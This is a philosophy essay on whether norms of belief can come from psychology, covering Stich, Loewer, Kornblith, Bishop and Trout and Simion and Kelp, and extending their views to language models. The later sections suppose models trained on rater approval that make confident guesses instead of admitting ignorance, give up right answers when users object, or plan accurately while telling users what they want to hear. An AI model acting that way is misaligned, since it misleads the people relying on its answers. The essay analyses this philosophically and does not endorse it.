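On Stich's own view, which he calls pragmatism, we first name what we value for its own sake, such as health or our children's welfare, and then find out empirically which ways of reasoning are most likely to secure it. According to Labinaz, Stich's 1990 book compares a way of reasoning only with alternatives that people could actually use. It would be pointless to criticise a nurse for not running through ten thousand possible diagnoses in her head. The best way of reasoning may also differ from person to person, because people have different values and circumstances.

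Stich's model for the empirical work was the research of Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, who studied how scientists make discoveries and wrote programs to imitate them. Kulkarni and Simon, for example, studied Hans Krebs' discovery of the ornithine cycle, the series of reactions by which the liver makes urea. They used a historian's account, based on Krebs' publications, laboratory notebooks and interviews, to extract rules of thumb that Krebs seemed to have followed. They then built these rules into a program called KEKADA, which simulated the discovery.

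Simon and his colleagues also wrote BACON, a program that looks for laws in tables of numbers. If two quantities rise together, it computes their ratio, and if one rises as the other falls, it computes their product. For example, three imaginary planets might be at distances of 1, 4 and 9 from their sun, with years lasting 1, 8 and 27. The distance *D* and the period *P* rise together, so the program computes *D*/*P* and gets 1, 1/2 and 1/3. These numbers fall as *D* rises, so it multiplies *D*/*P* by *D* and gets *D*²/*P*, which is 1, 2 and 3. This rises as *D*/*P* falls, so it multiplies *D*²/*P* by *D*/*P* and gets *D*³/*P*², which is 1 for all three planets, the constant ratio described by Kepler's third law.

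Programs suit Stich's purpose because researchers can remove a rule and see whether the program still makes the discovery. But the researchers had to choose whom to imitate before they began. Krebs is an obvious choice for anyone who wants to know how living things work, but a poor one for someone who only wants to know how to be happy, so a description of his reasoning can serve as advice only for people who want the kind of thing he achieved.

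In a review of Stich's *The Fragmentation of Reason*, Solomon (1994) doubts that people are any better at securing happiness than at finding the truth, since they misjudge how much they will value things in the future. This would matter if Stich had to show that we already reason well by pragmatic standards, but a standard can be good even if we do badly by it.

Labinaz objects that a pragmatist cannot decide which way of reasoning is better when two people with different goals face the same problem. Stich can accept this and reply that there is nothing to decide until someone says whose goals matter. As Michael Bishop noticed, Stich's test is the same for everyone. Stich always asks which way of reasoning is most likely to bring about the things a person values for their own sake. This has an uncomfortable consequence, since he must rate a swindler's reasoning highly if it helps the swindler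 get what he values.

### Whether scientists can rule goals out

Solomon also complains that Stich hardly discusses which goals are appropriate, although people argue about the proper goals of science. Larry Laudan thought that scientific findings could help settle such arguments. In *Science and Values* (1984), he held that we have reason to give up a goal if we discover that no one can reach it, or that no one could tell whether they had. He also held that we have reason to change our goals if they conflict with one another or with our actual practice.

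Quine argued this way when he gave up the search for certainty because no one could reach it. In one of Laudan's historical cases, eighteenth-century scientists claimed to accept only what they could infer from observation, but they explained gravity or the workings of the nerves by invisible particles and fluids. Laudan argued that this conflict helped to persuade some of them to allow hypotheses about unobservable things.

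Scientific findings can therefore count against a goal, and Stich would be wrong to treat goals as beyond criticism. But Laudan also needs the norm that we should not pursue what we cannot achieve. Part of this norm is sound, because "ought" implies "can", so no one is obliged to be certain if certainty is impossible. Certainty may still be worth approaching, though. A surgeon who aims to lose no patients, knowing that she will lose some, may lose fewer because of that aim.

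Findings that goals conflict leave even more open. Suppose a historian wants to answer every question about chemists' birth years and never make a mistake, but the surviving records settle only 60% of the cases. She can answer everything and accept some errors, or answer only the settled cases. She can learn from the records that she can't meet both goals, but not which one to give up.

Many goals would also pass both of Laudan's tests, so the tests shorten the list but someone still has to choose from it. Predicting eclipses and tracing the ancestors of minor chemists are both possible, and neither goal rules out the other, but someone with time for only one has to choose. Laudan did not expect the tests to leave a single goal. He argues in *The Epistemic, the Cognitive, and the Social* that sound science relies on many standards besides epistemic ones, and that philosophers who treat the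 philosophy of science as applied epistemology have to call much of that science irrational.

### The Genie's offers

Stich's argument from idiosyncrasy concerns whether justification or truth belongs on that list. Stich imagines a Genie who offers to change how our minds work. One change would give us more justified beliefs and fewer unjustified ones. Another would give us more true beliefs and fewer false ones. The Genie removes every practical obstacle, so we only have to decide what we want. Developers who retrain a language model have a similar choice, though the practical obstacles remain and the system they change is not their own mind.

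Stich reasons that we would accept an offer only if we valued what it brings, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. He thinks that once most of us understand what justification and truth are, we won't value them in either way.

Stich starts with justification, using Alvin Goldman's analysis, on which a belief is justified, in the ordinary sense, if it comes from a process that produces a high enough ratio of true beliefs to false ones. Goldman measured this ratio in "normal worlds", the possible worlds in which our most general beliefs about reality are true. Suppose 95% of the beliefs a process produces would be true in normal worlds, but only 80% are true in the actual world, and we set the threshold at 90%. The beliefs are justified by Goldman's definition, but not if we measure in the actual world or raise the threshold to 96%. Each adjustment produces a slightly different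 notion, which we can call JUSTIFICATION*. Stich sees nothing special about our ordinary notion. If the Genie offered him either more justified beliefs or more JUSTIFIED* ones, he wouldn't know which to pick.

This is persuasive against anyone who wants her beliefs to meet the ordinary standard simply because it is ordinary. But someone who wants true beliefs can choose between the notions. She should measure the process in the actual world, since that is where she will use it. Stich had made a similar point in a note to his 1988 paper. If justification matters to her because of its link with truth, then she ultimately values truth. The argument from idiosyncrasy therefore depends on whether Stich can also make it against valuing truth.

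### "Thales drank water"

Stich assumes that a belief is a state of the brain. Such a state can be true or false only if we have a way of pairing it with a possible state of affairs, and he calls this way of pairing an interpretation function. For the belief that someone would express by saying "Thales drank water", the ordinary function pairs one part with a certain ancient sage and another part with H₂O, largely because causal chains connect the sage and the liquid with our thoughts. The belief is true if and only if that sage drank H₂O.

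Another function pairs the last part of the belief with H₂O or XYZ, philosophers' name for an imaginary liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Under this function, the belief is TRUE* if the sage drank either liquid, so if he only ever drank XYZ, it is TRUE* but not true. Other functions pair the first part with a different ancient person, and the variations are endless. Stich thinks it is mostly an accident that we inherited the ordinary function, since it depends on such "complex and quirky" causal links. He concludes that, for most of us, true beliefs are not worth having for their own sake.

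He also doubts that true beliefs are the best means to other goals. In the 1990 book he describes a man who is about to take a flight that will crash. If the man has a true belief about the departure time, he catches the plane and dies, but if he thinks it leaves later than it does, he misses it and lives.

### Whether the alternatives give us a reason to stop caring about truth

Goldman took this argument to depend on other cultures having different standards, and suggested that we could add their standards to our own. Stich replied that alternative standards matter whether or not anyone uses them, and that learning to apply a standard is different from caring about it. He could learn to rate beliefs by their agreement with a venerated text, but he would not want his own beliefs to agree with it. This answers Goldman well but weakens Stich's own case. If a standard's existence gives him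 no reason to care about it, it is unclear why the existence of TRUTH* should give anyone a reason to stop caring about truth.

Solomon similarly argues that if there are several acceptable notions of truth, we should give up the idea that exactly one set of sentences is true, but we can still care about truth. She adds that Stich never shows that the notions differ much. The Thales example supports her, because there is no XYZ on Earth, so a historian who wanted TRUE* beliefs about what Thales drank would reach the same beliefs as one who wanted true ones.

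Stich later treated such notions as less arbitrary. In *Replies to Critics*, he recalls suggesting that linguists, anthropologists and evolutionary biologists might each need a different notion of reference, the relation between a thought or word and what it is about. If so, we can judge each notion by how well it serves the field that uses it, and the existence of many similar notions does not make it arbitrary.

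William Lycan agreed with Stich that some properties closely related to truth might serve us better than truth does. He compared keeping truth to driving on the right, since it doesn't matter which side we choose as long as everyone chooses the same one, and changing sides takes a lot of effort. Stich replied that drivers have only two options, whereas we might improve our notion of truth through small changes. Lycan also thought that natural selection could not have given us beliefs with a more useful property than truth, because which beliefs are useful varies too much from one person's life to another's. Stich called this an empirical question on which neither of them had much evidence.

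Gilbert Harman raised a more basic objection. He distinguished a transcendent notion of truth, which applies to anyone's beliefs through an interpretation function, from an immanent notion, which applies only to one's own thoughts. On the immanent notion, "Thales drank water" is true if Thales drank water. A historian who wants the truth about this wants only to believe that Thales drank water if he did and not to believe it if he didn't. She can want this without any view about brain states or causal chains.

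Stich replied that people who value immanent truth ought to refuse new concepts. A schoolboy who has never heard of valence cannot say, in his own terms, what would make it true that hydrogen has a valence of +1. So if the Genie offers to teach him chemistry, he should decline, because none of the new beliefs could be immanently true for him. But the boy can want to learn chemistry and then answer its questions correctly, even if he does not know in advance what all the questions will be.

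Harman also suggested that Stich's argument would show that we should not care whether our desires come true. Stich said he had tried and failed to work out the details, but they seem easy to supply. The ordinary function pairs a thirsty man's desire for water with his drinking H₂O. Another function pairs it with his drinking H₂O or XYZ, so either drink would SATISFY* the desire. If we have no reason to prefer true beliefs to TRUE* ones, we seem to have no reason to prefer satisfied desires to SATISFIED* ones.

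Stich answered that a Genie who altered our desires to fit the world would be offering something like Stoicism, which appeals to hardly anyone. He may be right about the Genie, but Harman's objection is about how we pair a desire with what would satisfy it. Stich could say that a thirsty man wants water and does not care how philosophers pair his brain states with liquids. But then a historian can likewise say that she wants to know what Thales drank and does not care how philosophers interpret her brain states. If Stich rejects both replies, pragmatism has a problem too, because a pragmatist has to know what people value before she can find out which ways of reasoning help them get it.

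### What Harry should want to know

Loewer (1993), in *The Value of Truth*, used decision theory to defend truth as a means to other things. He compared having a true belief to making a good bet, which may still lose. In his version of the story, Harry's flight is equally likely to leave at eight or at nine, and the eight o'clock plane has a 2% chance of crashing. Harry can leave home at seven, in time for either flight, or at eight, in time only for the later one. Loewer gives each outcome a number for how good it would be for Harry:

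| | Flight at eight, crashes | Flight at eight, lands safely | Flight at nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Leave home at seven | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Leave home at eight | 8 | 8 | 11 |

If Harry has to decide without knowing the flight time, he should leave at seven, which has an expected value of 9.9, against 9.5 for leaving at eight. Now suppose he can find out the flight time first. If the flight is at eight, he should leave at seven, because a crash is unlikely and the expected value is 0.98 × 10 = 9.8. If it is at nine, he should leave at eight and get 11. The two times are equally likely, so his expected value before he finds out is 10.4.

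Loewer compares this with a policy of getting the departure time wrong, so that Harry believes "nine" when the flight is at eight and "eight" when it is at nine. He would then miss the eight o'clock flight and get 8, or arrive needlessly early for the nine o'clock flight and get 10, for an average of 9. (Loewer gives 8.9, apparently an arithmetic slip.) This policy saves Harry's life if the plane crashes, but its average payoff is lower. Labinaz makes the related point that a false belief would save Harry only by accident.

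The result about finding out the truth holds generally. For each possible outcome of an inquiry, we multiply the expected value of the best action given that outcome by the outcome's probability, then add up the products. The total is never less than the expected value of acting without the inquiry, because Harry could always ignore the outcome and do what he would have done anyway. The proof assumes that he updates his credences by Bayes' theorem and loses nothing by getting the information. For Harry, knowing the time adds 10.4 − 9.9 = 0.5 in expected value, so he should not check it if he would lose more than that by checking.

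Loewer acknowledges two limits to his argument. It covers only beliefs that bear on a decision, so it gives Harry no reason to care what Thales drank. It also relies on Harry's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose his flight leaves at eight and is almost certain to crash, but Harry is fairly sure it leaves at nine and would set off at eight if he did not check. Learning the time would then probably kill him, even though checking seemed sensible. Loewer answers that people who consult accurate timetables usually do better than those who do not. This seems right, but it is an observation about ordinary life and not part of the proof.

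He also grants that a property could be more useful than truth. For example, we could say that a belief about the departure time has this property whenever acting on it would lead to the best outcome. But Harry can look for such beliefs only by looking for true ones. He would do better still if he could find out about the crash, but then he would be learning another truth.

Anyone who believes that her plane leaves at nine also thinks it true that it leaves at nine, so she cannot knowingly follow a policy of acquiring false beliefs. Loewer therefore has to suppose that Harry chooses such a policy and then forgets it, which is a strange assumption about a person. The assumption is natural for language models, because a developer can choose the policy for a model without being misled by its answers. Loewer's proof gives a company that profits from unchecked answers no reason to correct an overconfident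 model, though it gives users a reason to want a different model.

### Accepting one argument without the other

Loewer defends truth in a way that fits the argument from diversity. He starts with the values Harry assigns to outcomes, including 10 for catching a safe flight at eight and 8 for missing it. A psychologist who knew exactly how Harry forms his beliefs could not infer from that knowledge that these values are the right ones. Given these values, we can calculate that finding out the departure time serves them.

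Stich's own work also shows that the arguments are separate. In 1988, he argued from diversity while listing truth, happiness and the power to predict nature among the values by which people might judge ways of reasoning. He said in a note that he thought it a mistake to count truth as valuable for its own sake, but he left the point for another paper and did not rely on it. Solomon likewise finds Stich's pragmatism more independent of his attack on truth than he suggests. She points out that he elsewhere accepts that scientists can aim to discover important truths.

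A developer can therefore agree that she could not learn what to aim for from any description of A and B. She can still decide to aim for true answers about obscure chemists, and choose B, without first comparing truth with TRUTH*. On Stich's view she could just as well have chosen another goal, but Kornblith thinks her other desires already give her a reason to care about truth.

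## Attempts to derive the goal of truth from needs or functions

Hilary Kornblith agrees with Stich that epistemic norms get their force from what people want. But in *Epistemic Normativity* (1993), he argues that anyone who wants anything at all has a reason to want true beliefs, because she needs them to find out how to get it. If he is right, nobody has to choose truth from a list of possible goals. Other philosophers start from evidence about which methods of prediction work, or from the history that explains why a way of forming beliefs exists.

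### Choosing a toaster

Kornblith first considers deriving epistemic norms from a particular desire, such as the desire to do science. Such norms would apply only to people with that desire, and he doubts that any particular desire is universal. Some people sincerely dislike technology and find something perverse in wanting to control nature. He therefore looks for a norm that applies to anyone with any goal.

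His example is a choice between two toasters. A shopper works out what would happen if she bought each one, decides how much she would value each result, and does some arithmetic. This is useful only if her beliefs about the toasters and about her own values are true, or at least her probabilities are accurate, and her arithmetic is correct. Now suppose she cares only about happiness and her mind produces whichever beliefs would make her happiest. She would favor the toaster she most enjoyed believing in, even if the other would make her happier once she owned it, so she might buy one that burns her toast.

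The argument also covers people who want to avoid the truth. Someone who wants to forget a painful memory needs a true belief about which hypnotist can help her. Kornblith concludes that the norm is hypothetical, because it depends on having goals, but also universal, because everyone has some. He would welcome an argument that people should seek truth regardless of their goals, but doesn't see how to make sense of one.

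This is a good argument for caring about truth, but a weaker one against Stich. Kornblith assumes that the minds Stich recommends would produce mostly false beliefs. But burnt toast counts against a way of reasoning on Stich's own pragmatic test, so the shopper's cheerful mind would fail it. Stich can agree that true beliefs are usually useful and still allow exceptions, like the man who misses a doomed flight because he has the time wrong. Kornblith could answer that nobody can pick out the exceptions in advance without knowing a lot about what is true, so it is better to judge minds by their general accuracy.

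Kornblith admits in a note that Stich would also deny that the shopper's calculation needs truth rather than TRUTH*, and says that he cannot address the point adequately. Miščević addresses it in *Relativism-pragmatism and the goals of cognition*, arguing that the various notions of truth all serve one higher goal, which is to believe something only if it is so. This goal is close to Harman's immanent notion of truth. Miščević adds that thinkers could not choose between the various notions of truth anyway, because nobody chooses how to interpret the language she thinks in.

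Like Loewer's argument, the toaster argument gives the shopper a reason to care only about truths that bear on her decisions. She cannot foresee everything she will need to know, so she has some reason to want a mind that is reliable in general, but reliability takes time. Kornblith accepts this and says a perfectly accurate system would be of little value if it finished its calculations too late to act on them. How much accuracy to give up for speed depends on what the shopper wants, so two people could accept his norm and still disagree about which of two ways of reasoning is better.

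### Knowledge as a natural kind

In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002), Kornblith also claimed that knowledge is a natural kind, like gold or water. Members of a natural kind share properties that scientists can use to explain and predict things. On Kornblith's view, knowledge is true belief that comes from a reliable process, and people who study animal behaviour need this notion to explain how species survive. One of his examples is the piping plover, a small shore bird that leads predators away from its nest by pretending to have a broken wing. To do this, the plover must track where the predator is and whether it is following. A single true belief could explain one escape, but explaining why plovers still behave this way after many generations requires a reliable capacity for forming true beliefs.

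This claim helps against Stich's argument from idiosyncrasy. If biologists need the notion of knowledge to explain the behaviour of plovers, the notion is not just something English speakers happened to inherit. But the claim doesn't supply a norm. Gold is a natural kind, but its atomic number doesn't imply that anyone should want it. Stich counts the study of what knowledge is as descriptive epistemology, which can be done without making normative claims. Kornblith can agree, because the toaster argument is supposed to supply the norm.

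It is also unclear whether a trained network belongs to the same kind as a plover. Stich, writing about attempts to treat morality as a natural kind, warns that clear examples of something sometimes turn out to belong to two kinds, as happened with jade. In Kornblith's explanation, reliability and survival go together because plovers' true beliefs helped keep plovers alive. A network's right answers help preserve the process that produced them only if training rewards right answers.

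### Models with no goals of their own

The toaster argument depends on the shopper having goals. A language model that answers questions about chemists may have none. If so, the argument gives it no reason to want accurate beliefs, just as a thermometer has no reason to want an accurate reading.

The people who read the thermometer have a reason to want it to be accurate, and so do people who use the model. A genealogist who needs an obscure chemist's birth year has a reason to prefer the imaginary model B, which works from a record of his death, to A. Her goals therefore support a norm about which model to use, but only because she will believe the model's answer. If she knew that a clock always ran ten minutes fast, it would be just as useful to her as an accurate one, and so would a model with a known, regular error.

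A developer's goals may not support the same norm. Kornblith's argument implies that a company profiting from unchecked answers needs accurate beliefs about what users will accept, but not that it needs to give users accurate answers.

The argument applies more directly to a system that plans. A model asked to book the cheapest train to Vienna has to predict each booking's price and each train's arrival time, and it would need accurate predictions for any other destination too. This is true whether the model wants to book the train or only behaves as if it did. But a system can plan accurately and still give misleading answers. A system that pursued its users' approval would do best with accurate information about both the chemist's birth year and the year the user would like to hear. Kornblith's argument would support accuracy in whatever internal states the system uses to plan, but would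 leave open what it should say.

### Learning from methods that work

Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout begin with evidence about how to make better judgments. Bishop and Trout (2005), in *The Pathologies of Standard Analytic Epistemology*, give the name "Ameliorative Psychology" to research that produces advice on reasoning, including work in statistics and machine learning. Their best example is a rule that Lewis Goldberg published in 1965 for deciding whether a psychiatric patient was neurotic or psychotic, a division that psychiatrists used at the time. The rule takes five scores from a personality questionnaire:

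*x* = (L + Pa + Sc) − (Hy + Pt)

If *x* is below 45, the diagnosis is neurosis, and otherwise it is psychosis. For example, a patient with scores of 50, 65 and 70 on the first three scales and 60 and 75 on the other two has *x* = 185 − 135 = 50, so the rule classes her as psychotic. The rule was right for 70% of 861 patients. The 29 clinicians Goldberg compared it with were right between 55% and 67% of the time, and those with doctorates did no better than students.

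Bishop and Trout conclude that clinicians ought to use the rule. They expect critics to accuse them of deriving an "ought" from an "is", and reply that their critics do the same. Many epistemologists reject a theory of justification if it conflicts with their considered judgments about examples. Bishop and Trout argue that a theory tested this way describes how a small group of people with philosophy degrees judge beliefs, and that this description needs a link to norms as much as psychology does. The comparison is fair, but as Bishop and Trout say, it shows only that both sides still have to explain how to get from a description to a norm.

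Some attempts to derive the goal of truth appeal to results. People who reason better usually have more success, so success is evidence of good reasoning. For instance, clinicians who use a better rule for diagnosis choose better treatments, and more of their patients recover. Those recoveries are good evidence for the rule if we already want patients to recover, but a hospital that earned more from long stays could use the same evidence as a reason to avoid it.

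In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, published the same year, Bishop and Trout developed these ideas into a theory they call strategic reliabilism. It holds that people reason well when they use their limited time and effort efficiently, applying reliable methods to significant problems. If a clinician could raise her hit rate from 70% to 71% only by spending another hour with each patient, she might do more good by seeing more patients instead.

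The effort a method of reasoning takes depends on who is using it. Bishop and Trout recommend that doctors think about test results as numbers of people rather than percentages, because Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that people reason better this way. Suppose that 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, that 8 of the 10 test positive, and that 95 healthy people also test positive. Then it is easy to see that only 8 of the 103 people with positive results are ill. This advice depends on a fact about human minds, so it might be useless for a network that handled percentages equally well.

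### Who decides which problems are significant

Significance can change the ranking of two methods even when nobody disputes how reliable they are. Model A was right about 95% of famous chemists and 20% of obscure ones, and B about 85% and 60%. Suppose that users ask 900 questions about famous chemists and 100 about obscure ones. A gets 855 + 20 = 875 right, and B gets 765 + 60 = 825, so A is better if every question counts the same. If a question about an obscure chemist counts *w* times as much as one about a famous chemist, B scores higher when

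765 + 60*w* > 855 + 20*w*,

which is true when *w* is greater than 2.25. Tests of the two models can tell us that the ranking changes at 2.25, but not whether obscure chemists matter that much.

Bishop and Trout's book ties the significance of a problem to the weight of a person's reasons for working on it, including moral reasons. This has an advantage over Stich's pragmatism, because a swindler's problem does not become significant just because he wants to solve it. But it brings a norm into the theory from outside psychology. Goldberg could find out how often his rule was right without measuring anyone's moral reasons. With a language model, developers often settle in practice how significant each kind of problem is when they decide how many questions of each kind to use in training and testing. They may do this without thinking about significance, for example if they use whatever questions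 are easiest to collect.

Bishop has also defended strategic reliabilism without assuming that truth is worth having. Unlike most of Stich's critics, he accepts the argument that we have no good reason to value true beliefs over TRUE* ones, but he thinks we cannot help valuing truth anyway. A theory on which people should believe whatever serves their interests would be hard to follow, so they might get more of what they want from a theory centred on truth that allows for some useful falsehoods. Similarly, a doctor may recommend a daily walk because she knows her patient would give up a harder exercise programme.

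Stich replies that Bishop gives no evidence for this. Stich has no difficulty recommending a way of reasoning that leads to fewer true beliefs, and he points out that Bishop and Trout criticise L. Jonathan Cohen for doing much the same. Ordinary people may find such a method harder to adopt. But Stich says the question is whether they would still be drawn to truth once they accepted his account of it, and that Bishop can only guess at the answer. Stich is right about this, but his own claim that most people would stop valuing truth if they understood it is the same kind of guess.

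Bishop's defence would not carry over to language models in any case, because it relies on humans finding it hard to stop caring about truth. A developer who wants a model to give useful falsehoods has no obvious reason to expect the same difficulty with the model.

### What a process exists to do

Another way to get norms from facts is to ask why a process exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Ruth Millikan and Peter Graham among the philosophers who explain knowledge or justification by natural functions. Hearts both pump blood and make noise, but we have them because pumping blood helped keep our ancestors alive. Pumping blood is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that can't pump is defective whatever its owner wants. Graham applies this idea to belief-forming processes whose function is to produce true beliefs reliably. In his view, if such a process works normally,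 a person is entitled to the resulting belief, even if bad luck makes it false.

The difficulty is that natural selection favours survival, which does not always require true beliefs. Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass, and a predator causes one rustle in fifty. Running away uses 1 unit of energy, while staying when there is a predator leads to a loss equivalent to 1,000 units. The expected loss from staying is 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 units, so animals that always run will do better. If running involves believing that a predator is near, 98% of these beliefs are false, yet the process that produces them is performing its function. A defender of the function view could say that the animal hears the rustle accurately and responds cautiously. Even so, we have to find out case by case whether truth or caution explains why a process survived.

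In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) extend the function view to AI. They distinguish the function that designers intend a thing to have from the function it gets from a history of success. A knife usually has the same function in both senses, since its maker meant it to cut and people go on making knives because earlier ones cut well. But the two can differ. If the designers of a system for diagnosing cancer left out the ability to recognise a common tumour, the system would work as they planned but not as it should, since such systems continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours. Simion and Kelp hold that when the two functions conflict, the one that comes from past success overrides the one the designers intended.

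Deriving a norm of accuracy for a machine from a history of success is attractive because the machine needs no goals and its designers can be wrong about how it should work. This approach is less helpful for new inventions. The first system for diagnosing cancer had no history of success, so it could have only the function its designers gave it.

Dong-yong Choi's *The Trustworthiness of AI* objects that a system may have a function without being obliged to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion's *Trustworthy AI* (2024) replies that the obligation applies only when the system is operating normally in normal conditions. For example, a satellite navigation device that nobody has installed in a car does nothing wrong by failing to guide anyone. This reply clarifies when the obligation applies, but it doesn't explain why a history of success should create one.

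Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, doubts that the account works for systems whose function is not to represent the world. One of his examples is YouTube's recommender system, which exists to keep people watching and could do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that such a system would be trustworthy at keeping people watching, just as a gangster who promptly carries out his boss's orders is a trustworthy gang member. They add that moral norms still apply to the people who decide whether and how to use it. Their answer is consistent, but on this view a function determines only what makes something good of its kind, so we still need another reason to want a thing of that kind.

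### The function of a text predictor

After pretraining, a process inside a network exists because earlier versions of it helped to predict text. Although networks do not have offspring, this is close enough to a history of success to give the network the function of predicting text.

Suppose that a certain kind of sentence about bats always ends in either "blind" or "sighted", and that 70% of these sentences in the relevant text say that bats are blind, although bats can see. A perfect text predictor with no other information would give "blind" a probability of 0.7, because the scoring rule used in pretraining rewards matching the actual frequency. The network will then give the false ending 70% of the time if the software picks words according to these probabilities, and every time if the software always picks the most probable word. Neither result is a malfunction, since the network is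 predicting text as well as it can.

A network usually has earlier text to help it predict the next word. Suppose three quarters of the sentences about bats come from casual writers, who write "blind" 90% of the time, and the rest come from zoologists, who write it 10% of the time. The overall figure is still 70%, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. A perfect predictor that could distinguish the two kinds of writing would give "blind" a probability of 0.9 after a casual opening and 0.1 after a page of zoology. It would carry information about what zoologists say, and could produce the true answer after text like theirs. But it would still be predicting what someone would write, so it would repeat the zoologists' mistakes too.

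Some processes inside the network may be more closely connected to truth. If training preserved model B's method of subtracting ages from dates because correct subtraction helped to predict the years in biographies, then correct subtraction is part of the method's function, and a subtraction error is a malfunction. But correct subtraction helped because it matched what biographers wrote. If biographers regularly made the same subtraction mistake, training would favour a method that made it too.

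The sentences a model produces may also have functions of their own. As *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) explains, Millikan thinks that the function of declarative sentences is to get hearers to believe something. Simion and Kelp hold that people keep telling each other things because doing so has given hearers knowledge, so someone who tells us something without knowing it is doing it badly. By this standard, "Bats are blind" is a bad thing to tell a reader, whether a zoologist or a network produced it. But the standard comes from what people use sentences for, not from how a sentence was produced. A complete account of the network's training would not need to mention this standard to explain why the network printed "blind".

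### Training for approval

After post-training, the network's weights also depend on how people evaluate its responses, as *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) describes. Processes that pretraining produced may then survive because they help the model produce responses that people rate highly. If so, their function has changed, much as feathers may have kept animals warm before they helped birds fly.

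Whether the new function includes truth depends on how the raters work. Suppose that when a model does not know a chemist's birth year, its guesses are right 20% of the time. Busy raters approve 90% of confident right answers, 80% of confident wrong ones, and 30% of answers that admit ignorance. They therefore approve 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 82% of confident guesses, so training will favour guessing over admitting ignorance. If the raters instead look up every year and approve only 5% of the wrong answers, they approve 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22% of confident guesses, and training will favour admitting ignorance, even though the model's knowledge of chemists is the same.

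Developers can also train a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations. If they reward only the answers that pass, and the program's checks are sound, the model is rewarded only for true answers. This gives the developers some control over the model's function, but they have to decide to use it.

Suppose the developers intended the model's function to be accuracy but hired the busy raters, so training gave it the function of winning approval. Simion and Kelp's rule favoured accuracy in the case of the cancer system. Here it seems to favour the confident guess, because a function that comes from past success overrides the designers' plan. On this view, a model may be working properly when it gives up a right answer because its user objects.

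Simion and Kelp could reply that we should look at the history of question-answering systems rather than the history of one model's weights. Perhaps companies keep making such systems because users learn true things from them. If so, the confident guess is a malfunction after all. But companies may also keep making them because users enjoy the answers, in which case the guess is not a malfunction. Even if we knew how much each reason contributed, we would still have to decide whether to judge the model by what shaped its weights or by what keeps the product on sale.

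A genealogist who receives the confident guess can complain that the model should have admitted that it didn't know. If she means only that she needed to know whether she could rely on the answer, Kornblith's argument supports her. But she may mean that nobody should claim to be sure of something without good evidence, whatever they want and however they came to reason as they do.

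## The view that norms of belief do not depend on psychology

The genealogist's second complaint is that nobody should claim to be sure of something without good evidence. This norm does not mention anyone's goals or how anyone's mind works, and many philosophers think the basic norms of belief are like this. In their view, psychologists can find out whether people follow the norms, but no discovery about how people think could show that the norms are wrong.

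### Logic and the way people think

The logician Gottlob Frege, in 1884, and the philosopher Edmund Husserl, in 1900, attacked psychologism, the attempt to base logic and mathematics on psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they thought that if logic were based on psychology, its laws would be neither necessary nor knowable a priori (without relying on observation).

Suppose psychologists found that everyone reasons like this: if the chemist was born in Vienna, he was born in Austria; he was born in Austria; so he was born in Vienna. If the laws of logic described how people think, this finding would make the inference valid. But the inference is still bad, because he might have been born in Graz. We can see this without an experiment. Followers of Quine would dispute that we can know this without an experiment, since, as Roth notes, naturalists of this kind do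 not recognise any a priori truths. They can still accept that the inference is bad, because that requires only the fact that Austria has more than one city.

Frege and Husserl were right that logic does not describe how people think, but it does not follow that logic is a set of rules for what they should think. A historian who believes that a chemist was born in Vienna but not in Austria must be wrong about something. The laws of logic leave open which belief she should give up, and they do not give her a reason to care about being wrong. Husserl held that these laws are about truth and become rules for thinking only when someone is trying to think correctly.

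Hans Reichenbach extended the separation from psychology beyond logic to the rest of epistemology. In 1938 he distinguished the context of discovery, which covers how someone came to a belief, from the context of justification. He wrote that epistemology considers "a logical substitute rather than real processes". For example, a historian might get the idea that the chemist was born in 1868 from a dream, and later justify it by finding a baptism record with that date.

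This works well when a network prints a proof, since a mathematician can check each step without knowing how the network found it. It works less well for "1871, 90% sure", which has no steps to check. It can also miss a fault in how a person formed a belief. Suppose a second historian has the same dream and reads the same record, but believes the date only because of the dream. She has good grounds for her belief but does not use them. To criticise her for this, we need to know what caused the belief. A psychologist can tell us that, but the norm that people should rely on records rather than dreams needs another source.

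### Evidence that nobody wanted

Thomas Kelly (2003), in *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality*, argued that evidence gives people reasons for belief whatever their goals. Epistemic rationality, in his sense, is the kind people show when they believe what their evidence strongly supports and do not believe what it makes improbable. In one of his examples, someone who plans to see a film does not want to know how it ends, but a friend tells her. She then has a good reason to believe what the friend says, although believing it frustrates her only relevant desire.

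Kornblith could reply that a person who doesn't want to know how a film ends still wants a generally reliable mind, because she needs one for everything else. This explains why she should want to be the kind of person who believes her friends, but it does not fully explain her reason to believe the friend who tells her the ending. If a pill could make her forget the ending and do nothing else, taking it would serve her goals, but her friend's remark would be just as good evidence as before.

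Another reply is that the relevant goals belong to groups. People get much of their information from each other, so a community has an interest in its members following the evidence even when some of them would rather not. This answers the film example, but not the case of a community that shares the wrong goal. If every member of a sect wants to go on believing that its founder was born in 1871, a baptism record from 1868 is still evidence that he was not.

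Kelly's argument is persuasive against the view that a person's reasons for belief depend on her own goals, but it is less clear that the argument rules out every connection with goals. A driver should stop at a red light even when she is in a hurry and the road is empty, but we have the rule because it helps people get where they are going safely. Similarly, the norm of following the evidence might apply to everyone, whatever they want, and still have its authority because it is useful.

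### The deceived thinker

If evidence can justify a belief regardless of what the believer wants, perhaps it can also do so when her way of forming beliefs is unreliable. Lehrer and Cohen (1983), in *Justification, Truth, and Coherence*, imagine that a demon or a malevolent scientist has secretly made our perception, memory and inference unreliable, though our experiences and reasoning seem exactly as they would if all were well. If justified beliefs must come from a reliable process, then almost none of our beliefs in this scenario are justified. Lehrer and Cohen find this unacceptable. They think that to call a belief justified is to evaluate how well the believer has pursued the truth, and that we would have pursued it just as well if we were deceived in this way.

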